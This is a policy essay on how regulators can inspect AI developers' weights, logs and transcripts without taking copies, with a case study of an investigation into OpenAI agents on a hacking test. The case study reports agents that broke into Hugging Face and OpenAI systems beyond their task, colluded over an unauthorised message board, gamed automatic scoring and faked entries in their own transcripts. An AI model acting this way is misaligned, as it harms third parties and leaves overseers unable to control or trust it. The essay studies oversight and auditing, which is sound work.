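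Another agency that wants the records for its own question can normally demand them from the developer. This is slower than getting a copy from the first agency, but the second agency has to state what it wants to know, and the developer can challenge the demand.

### Imminent danger

These limits need an exception for emergencies. Kerr's proposal lets officers use non-responsive files to deal with an urgent danger, and an auditor who finds an unnoticed way for an agent to escape needs the same freedom. The exception should also cover sharing. If a transcript shows that an agent is inside a foreign hospital's computers, the regulator should warn the hospital and that country's authorities immediately, without waiting for the developer's consent.

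In an emergency, the regulator should share only what the recipient needs to stop the danger, such as an account name and a description of the flaw. It should write down its reasons within a day so that a judge can check them. A judge who thinks the emergency was invented can't take the information back, but can bar the regulator from using it to impose a fine.

### Clauses for the danger tests

For the records in the worked example, the access order could include these terms:

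1. Before any messages leave the developer, its outside lawyers remove the privileged ones and list each by date, sender, recipients and reason. They may not withhold a test result or log entry because a lawyer received it.
2. If the regulator disputes an item on the list, the developer sends the message under seal to a special master. Nobody at the regulator reads it before the special master decides and the time for an appeal has passed.
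3. If the auditor finds what looks like legal advice in the random sample, the auditor stops reading it and tells the developer's lawyers the same day.
4. The regulator keeps one working copy, which only named staff may open, and logs every search they run. A neutral custodian keeps a sealed copy with its hash and opens it only on a judge's order.
5. The regulator and the custodian delete their copies 90 days after the regulator closes the inquiry or, if it brings a case, after the last appeal.
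6. The regulator uses the records only to decide whether the developer ran the promised tests before internal use, and to act on any breach. If it has another question, it makes a new demand.
7. The regulator may give the records to another authority only for the same question, after ten working days' notice to the developer, and only if the recipient accepts clauses 4 to 6 in writing.
8. Clauses 6 and 7 do not prevent anyone from acting on an ongoing problem that could seriously harm people outside the company, or from telling the data protection authority about a breach of personal data that the developer has ignored.

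The regulator can't promise that nobody else will get the records. A grand jury could subpoena them, and in the Ninth Circuit its subpoena overrides even a judge's protective order in a civil case. The deletion deadline in clause 5 may protect the developer more than the promise in clause 7, because a grand jury can't obtain a copy that the regulator has already deleted.

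## Inspecting weights and logs without taking copies

A regulator that never copies a developer's records has no copies to leak, delete or surrender to a grand jury. This matters most for model weights, because they are the company's product and anyone who holds a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A copy can also fit on a portable drive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put one saved version of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes.

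A model's weights are billions of numbers, and an inspector can't tell from reading them whether the model would help with a cyberattack or whether it is the version that passed a test. To find out, the inspector has to run a computation, such as testing the model on a set of questions or hashing the weights file. The inspector needs only the result, so the computation can take place on the developer's machines. The same is true of a log of two million training episodes, which nobody would read in full. The EU AI Act lets officials demand access to weights, but its implementing rules don't specify where this computation must take place.

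### Supervised terminals

The simplest method is to bring the inspector to the records. American courts have long used this method in patent cases, where the opponent's experts read secret source code on a computer without an internet connection and can take away only a limited number of printed pages. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that part of an AI audit team view the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

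The inspector brings test questions and programs, and leaves with notes and results that the developer has checked for secrets. The developer relies on the inspector not to disclose what they remember, although 810 gigabytes is far too much to memorise. The inspector also has to trust a machine that the developer set up, and can't confirm from the screen that the file labelled "March" is the version employees used in March.

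Inspectors can also lose their work through ordinary failures. In the New York copyright lawsuits, the publishers' experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of these machines. The publishers did not allege that this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested. An inspector should have a neutral custodian keep a daily sealed copy of the inspector's own work, which need not include the developer's records.

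A supervised room also lets the developer see what the inspector is looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that auditors have secrets to protect too, and that current methods protect them poorly. This exposure matters little when an auditor is reading old transcripts, but a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass the test. Inspection in a supervised room is also slow, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical infrastructure that can handle many more requests.

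### Queries that the developer runs

In query-only inspection, the inspector writes the question as a program, the developer runs it on its own records, and the inspector receives only the answer. The inspector has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the full set of real records.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model tampered with the tests that scored its work during training. The developer has logs of 2,000,000 training episodes. The query could go like this:

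1. The developer computes a hash of each episode, then one hash of the whole list, and gives the auditor that last string.
2. Only then does the auditor send the classifier, a program that sorts episodes into those that seem to show tampering and those that don't. Its instructions define tampering and include borderline examples.
3. The developer runs the classifier on every episode and returns the number it flagged, with the flagged episodes' positions in the list.
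4. The auditor picks 400 flagged episodes at random, checks their hashes against the list, and reads them at a supervised terminal. Only the number that really show tampering leaves the room.

The developer gives the auditor a hash of the log before learning the question, so that it can't then remove awkward episodes without being detected. But the hash only shows that the log hasn't changed since the hash was computed. To check that the log was complete, the auditor can compare the number of episodes in it with the number implied by the training run's settings. A run of 1,000 steps with 2,000 episodes each should have 2,000,000 episodes.

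Suppose 2,000 episodes really show tampering, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Those error rates sound good, but the count is badly wrong:

| | Tampering | No tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 19,980 | 21,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 1,978,020 | 1,978,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

The developer would return a count of 21,780, almost eleven times the true number, because a small error rate applied to nearly two million innocent episodes produces many false alarms. In principle, arithmetic can correct this. If the classifier flags a share *s* of real cases and a share *f* of the rest, the true number is (flagged − *f* × total) / (*s* − *f*), which here is (21,780 − 20,000) / 0.89 = 2,000.

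In practice the correction is fragile because nobody knows *f* exactly. If the auditor took *f* to be 0.9%, the formula would give about 4,240 cases, but at 1.1% it would give a negative number. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 episodes that people had already confirmed to be innocent.

The sample of 400 works much better. About 33 of those episodes would be real cases, which puts the total among flagged episodes between roughly 1,300 and 2,500, whatever *f* is. The sample doesn't measure how many cases the classifier missed. Reading random unflagged episodes helps little, because even if the auditor read 3,000 and found no cases, the classifier could still have missed nearly 2,000. The auditor can instead run the classifier on 200 episodes already known to show tampering. If it catches 180, the auditor divides the estimate by 0.9, though the known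 cases may be easier to spot than the real ones.

A second, more careful classifier could also check the flagged episodes. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 1,620 real cases and about 200 false ones. But two language models reading the same transcript will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the auditor would still need the sample.

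A series of counts can reveal private information even if each count is harmless on its own. Someone who asks how many episodes involved a certain customer's data, then asks again leaving out one day, can subtract to find the number for that day. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that defends against this by adding a little random noise to each count and hiding any result below five. With the noise it describes, a simple count would usually be within three of the true number.

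That is sensible for statistics about people, but the second defence would be a mistake in a safety inspection. If an agent escaped from its test environment even once, the inspector needs to see that count. It is better to limit the number of queries, log them all, and require the inspector to explain how each relates to the stated question.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets two parties run a computation on secret data from both, using a machine that neither can look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and produces a signed hash of the software running inside. Before sending anything, both sides can use the hash to check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

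OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested this kind of inspection in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code. The model was GPT-2, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that both were public, so the trial did not protect any real secrets.

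In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

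The second half of that claim depends on trusting Google more than an evaluator would like. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the signed hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that outsiders could not rebuild all of the software to confirm that it matched. Some of Google's code for running the model was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

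A regulator that suspects the developer of cheating should be stricter about where the enclave runs. It could insist on another company's cloud, but then the developer would have to send its weights to a possible competitor. If the enclave ran on the regulator's own machines, the regulator would have the best opportunity to attack the chips physically. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA, which makes the chips, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it offers. A neutral data centre that both sides can watch seems the least bad choice.

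Scale is the other problem. The Gemini trial ran Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of the traffic between them might reveal something about the model's design. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Fingerprints of the deployed model

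An enclave can show which software ran on a set of weights, but the developer chooses those weights. If the developer supplies a well-behaved model while its employees use a different one, the inspector learns nothing about the model in use, even if the test is secure. The inspector has to confirm that the inspected model is the deployed one, most simply by comparing their hashes.

A hash comparison can fail even when nobody has retrained the model. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision before deployment because the smaller model runs faster, and this changes every hash. The auditor can have the developer repeat the conversion on the tested version at a supervised terminal. If the new hash matches the deployed one, the conversion explains the difference.

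A hash that the developer computes in December also doesn't prove which file its employees used in March. The developer can fix this with very little effort by sending a neutral custodian the hash of each version on the day it tests that version, and again on the day it puts a version to use. The hashes reveal nothing about the model, and nobody can backdate them.

Other fingerprints come from a model's behaviour while it runs. *TOPLOC* records a compact trace of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 words or word fragments the model writes. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that checking such a fingerprint requires the weights and the full text the model was given. An auditor at a supervised terminal can therefore do the check, while a customer can't.

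### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a danger test, the developer would commit to its weights by publishing a short string that matches only those weights. The auditor would then choose the questions, and the developer would run the model on them and return the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker, but the proof would not establish that the committed model is the deployed one.

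Early research aimed at the harder problem of proving how a model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer shows a verifier its data, settings and saved versions of the model. Models briefly overfit to data they have just been trained on, so the verifier can test the developer's account by looking for signs that a model had recently seen particular data. The method was fairly practical, but it was not zero-knowledge, because the verifier saw the records. ZkAudit (2024) kept the data and weights secret by proving each training step cryptographically. At the reported 328 seconds per step for a small image model, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than a year.

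Most recent systems avoid this burden by proving what a finished model does. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on text that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model produced a whole reply. FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, has been the most ambitious in scale.

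| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate parts |
| Sable (2026) | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
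| FlashProve (2026) | By default, the next token after a passage | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as normal processing |

A company is unlikely to pay 70 times its normal computing cost to produce a proof for every reply to its customers, but for an audit the cost is trivial. Solberg puts a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), so proofs for a thousand test questions of that length would cost about $64. Proofs for frontier models would cost more, but no regulator needs millions of them.

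Other limits matter more than the price. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Both systems prove the behaviour of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which suits the mathematics better than the arithmetic AI companies normally use. In one of Solberg's tests, the copy's first choice of next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Such a copy is probably close enough to show whether a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't establish exactly what the deployed model output on a given day.

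Song tries to solve this by checking random parts of the computation that the company actually ran. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the committed computation and still pass. Tighter settings require more samples and more work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling, which saves time. A complete proof for a model with seven billion weights took 388 seconds, while committing to a full record of the computation for later spot checks took about six thousandths of a second.

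A method for proving how an entire frontier training run was carried out exists only as a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer publish hashes of its intermediate results during training and later prove that it carried out randomly chosen steps as claimed. An outside device would record the traffic between the computers, since a developer could otherwise invent a consistent history for a run that never took place. They estimate that this would add $2–10 million to the cost of a $100 million run and that a working prototype would take about three years. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, and where an investigator would most want to look for tampering with tests.

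MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is probably right about the order in which to try these methods. Under its proposal, inspectors would start by checking random samples of previously committed records in rooms with no outside connection, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if those mature and become the better choice.

### Managed access in arms control

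Weapons inspectors have long had to inspect sites that hold many secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off its computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, much like a query that returns only a yes or no. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

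In return, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors may collect only facts related to the suspected violation, and may not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant.

The 1997 Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is stricter with the host state than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state may have done its duty if it tried hard, even if the question is still open. Under the Protocol, a state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a bomb. But the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site. The state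 can therefore withhold information only to the extent that the agency can still answer that question.

The IAEA's version is the better model for AI. A developer could refuse to hand over its weights if it offered a terminal, a query or an enclave test that let the inspector answer the same question. If the inspector explained why that was not enough, the developer would have to offer more access. This would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which do not require the Commission to try more limited access first. It would also stop a developer from citing trade secrets to refuse access altogether.

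The comparison has limits. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well its version would work in a real dispute. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find uranium traces that the operator failed to clean away, whereas an AI developer's log contains only what its own systems wrote. It is therefore very important that developers deposit hashes before anyone has a reason to alter the records.

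Arms control experts also faced the enclave problem decades ago. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a secret weapon component and show only a green or red light. The owner had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, and the inspectors that it wasn't rigged to show green, so each side would prefer to build it. One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. A regulator could do the same with the machines for an enclave test.

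### The danger tests without copies

The regulator in the worked example can settle most of its question without anyone outside the developer holding the weights. If the tested version and the version employees used have the same hash, and a custodian received both hashes at the time, nobody needs to examine the weights further. If the hashes differ, the auditor watches the developer repeat any conversion to lower precision.

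If a conversion doesn't produce exactly the same file each time, the auditor can run the same thousand questions on both versions at a terminal and compare the answers. Small differences are normal, so the auditor should first convert the tested version several times and see how much its answers vary. A much larger difference between the two versions suggests that someone trained the model further after the tests.

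If the developer has deleted the tested version, no enclave or proof can recover it. The auditor would have to use the training log to answer a narrower question: did any training step take place between the date of the test and the first use by an employee? The answer is a yes or no and a date.

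## An investigation limited to seven questions

A regulator can ask one narrow question about a training log because it knows roughly what the log contains. Setting the scope of an investigation is much harder when nobody outside the company knows what happened, as after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers still agreed on narrow limits, and the team published enough about its methods to show what the investigation lost because of them.

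In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

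### The terms

On 29 July Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models work together?
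7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is reasonable, but the list had no matching question about whether OpenAI's safeguards had contributed.

OpenAI also chose the dates. It started the period on 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal system from which agents fetched software, and ended it on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. In practice the investigation covered one week. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which it said erased all earlier messages, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before then. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

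All other questions were out of scope. The researchers could not look into how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The date limit also excluded agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

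The researchers could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away after it helped break into another company, but could still have allowed supervised tests on an isolated machine.

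OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made important redactions that the text does not mention. This is a good safeguard because it warns readers that something is missing without revealing what it is, though readers have to trust the researchers' view of what is important.

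### From two days to six

The researchers were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice because each draft of their report described gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
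| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Clearer on the agents' reasoning, unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete account of the week |

During the first visit the researchers asked for broader data, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and every message-board entry that followed the agents' naming convention. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, so they added up to only about 70,000 messages and files. But the full set arrived late on the last day, leaving little time to study it.

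On 3 August the researchers proposed a wider set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time. The researchers had offered to go ahead without it if their report described what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option. The second visit therefore gave the researchers mainly more time and a chance to question staff. They used it to work out when each action took place and to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. The tracing showed that most of the activity came from agents whose transcripts they did not have. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

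In document-search terms, that is a recall of 30%. OpenAI said it picked these transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A set chosen this way is better suited to a question about the attack than to one about how agents worked together. But the indicators also included the message board's address, so it is hard to see why the search missed so many of the board's users.

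For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the researchers had suggested. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some already in the earlier set. An outsider can understand this rule and could check it by rerunning the search, which was not true of the list of indicators.

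With the larger set of transcripts, the researchers could see which agents had written and read most of the messages, and they corrected some misunderstandings. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others. They also followed up the results of an earlier scan for deception and found that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which the scan had missed. The extra time may therefore have mattered as much as the extra transcripts.

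If the investigation had ended after two days, the answers on concealment and collaboration would have been much weaker. But the researchers had already warned in their first draft that the data might be incomplete, so they would not have been confidently wrong. By the second visit they could measure how much data was missing, because they had two separate records of the same events and could look for each message in the transcripts. An investigator with only transcripts chosen by the company could not have done this.

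### How complete and reliable the records were

The researchers repeated the tracing on the final set. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93. Another six seemed to come from agents in the set, but the action was missing or the search could not find it, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. The remaining message had no known author.

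From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly too strong if it rests on this sample alone, because with one miss in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends down to about 94.5%. For the 93 exact matches, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. By a separate estimate, the transcripts had lost 3–4% of activity in system resets, which fits the tracing results reasonably well.

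A sample of messages from the board also leaves out any agent that never used the board. The researchers found agents sharing files through other services, though their scans suggested that this was a small part of the communication. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of what agents had exchanged through Artifactory, an estimate the researchers thought plausible but did not check carefully.

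The researchers also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was off by nine hours. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check. This small request let the researchers test their whole timeline without direct access to OpenAI's systems.

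The falsified entries are a more serious problem. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the set, contained commands or results that an agent had faked. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Rather than human investigators, the agents seemed to be trying to deceive an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. However, the scan missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher, and a successful forgery might leave no trace. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical systems. Investigators should want the same, since reading transcripts at a secure terminal does not protect them from forgeries.

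The end date excluded later events that might have altered evidence from the week under investigation. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran Artifactory, so they could have changed or deleted messages from that week before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The researchers thought this unlikely, because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and the agents had little reason to do so. But they couldn't check, because they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

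### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The researchers did not accept payment.

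These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had labelled the change as something harmless. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

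GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on it could weaken the investigation. They were clearly right that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The answer is to use a different model for at least part of the reading. Using a competitor's model would mean sending that competitor OpenAI's transcripts, but an open-weight model could run on OpenAI's own computers. It might be less capable, but it would have no connection with the models under investigation, and the researchers could have compared its results with Sol's on a few hundred transcripts.

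### What the questions left out

Within those limits, the team gave useful answers to all seven questions. The agents' instructions allowed only one specified method for each task, and that method could not work for an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test. This helped lead agents to cheat, so the answer to OpenAI's own question was yes. Agents collaborated on a large scale. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. They frequently reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people, and none warned a human.

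The answer to the first question is the least complete. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released publicly, and OpenAI said the main model was a research model not intended for production. Because OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it used the main model, readers can't tell whether its staff were relying on it for other work.

The most important question the researchers could not ask was probably about OpenAI's decision to continue testing. Heavy use by the agents caused Artifactory to fail on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused some tests while it fixed the problem, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were exchanging messages again. The researchers included these events in their timeline but could not examine what OpenAI's staff knew when they approved the restart, or whether the decision was reasonable. A regulator would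 want to know both, and the answers would be in a few days of internal messages.

Some information about the other excluded questions came out anyway. Several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a broader pattern. OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous hacking for the test, and the team thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though judging this was out of scope. METR also lists a later project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses. That project covers part of the question about safeguards, but not how the safeguards performed in July.

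Much less is known about the break-in at OpenAI, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report mentions only in passing that the model came from its newer Astra family, though it was not the version intended for release. The break-in at OpenAI may matter more for safety than the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer relies on its own computers to control its models.

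### The critics and METR's July proposal

Many of the objections appear in comments on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One commenter welcomed the investigation but called it "way too narrowly scoped", objecting that the researchers could not study the attack on OpenAI, ask where the behaviour came from or run the main model. The commenter added that relying on a model that had joined in the attack might be acceptable now but would fail catastrophically if models were really scheming together.

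Another commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same researchers next time. This commenter wanted the kind of access to companies that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has, and suggested that the law should require it for serious incidents if AI companies did not offer it. Others were more positive. One pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their first access was not enough, and another thought the result was much better than the company's account alone.

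METR acknowledges the conflict of interest in a footnote. The researchers say that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if METR did not need OpenAI's cooperation again.

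METR's proposal of 28 July went much further than the agreement it reached the next day. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would establish what the agents did and look for the causes, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the company's planned remedies would address those causes.

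For this they would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and access to the training data. The most thorough investigations would include ablation experiments, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. In August the researchers eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke to nine OpenAI staff, but they could run only the less important of the two models and had no access to training data.

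METR estimated that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation is a fair example of a narrower one, and is a problem only if OpenAI or the public treats it as the full investigation.

### Whether the scope was at fault

The critics are right about most of what was missing, but the investigation's defined scope did not cause all of the gaps. The seven questions helped the researchers get more data, because the researchers could show that 285 transcripts were too few to explain how the agents had worked together. OpenAI then found the rest. A general request to look around would have given the researchers no standard for showing that the data was insufficient, and OpenAI would have had more reason to refuse it. The researchers also published within about six weeks of the attack, which they could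 hardly have done if they had also investigated the causes in training.

The main fault was that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had so much control over the scope. It set the dates, made the first selection of transcripts and could redact material. The agreed questions were almost entirely about the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and remedies. The resulting account of what the agents did wrong is detailed and apparently honest, but it contains very little about what OpenAI may have done wrong. It could therefore leave readers with too favourable a view of the company even if every sentence is true.

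OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the researchers in when apparently no law required it to, and for giving them more than it had first offered. If METR had insisted on its full proposal, OpenAI might have refused, leaving the public with only the company's own report. That is a good reason for METR to accept the terms, but not a reason for a regulator with legal powers, such as those already investigating OpenAI, to copy them.

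A regulator could keep most of the seven questions and add one about the decision to restart the tests. It should define the investigation period by events, from the first known unauthorised message until the agents had lost access to every system they had entered. Investigators should also be able to look outside that period to check whether the records have been altered. OpenAI could still ask for redactions to protect its research, but someone else should decide when the two sides disagree.

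Control over dates would matter just as much in the worked example. A developer that chose the period under investigation could start it on the day it officially gave the new model to its engineers, and the investigator would never see earlier log entries.

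## Experiments on how much access audits need

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack could not run the main model behind it, and at least one critic considered this a serious gap. Auditors usually want more access than developers want to give, and for years neither side had much evidence of how much the extra access helped. Researchers have since begun to measure this by giving auditors different kinds of access to models with known faults and counting how often they find the faults. Nearly all of these experiments test access to models, so they cover only part of the access regulators ask for.

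### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the standard case that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. With only inputs and outputs, they also can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

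White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. From outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If there is no difference, pandering is much less likely.

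Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, source code, training data and the findings of internal tests. This is closest to what regulators demand, and white-box access can't replace it, because a model's weights don't show how carefully its developer tested it. However, they support this part of their argument only with reasoning and examples. One example is that researchers who could read widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

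Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more cautious. They treat black-box access as the necessary minimum because it shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access, but they leave open which audits need more. That seems the better framing, since an auditor who needs white-box access for one question may not need it for another.

### What later tests found

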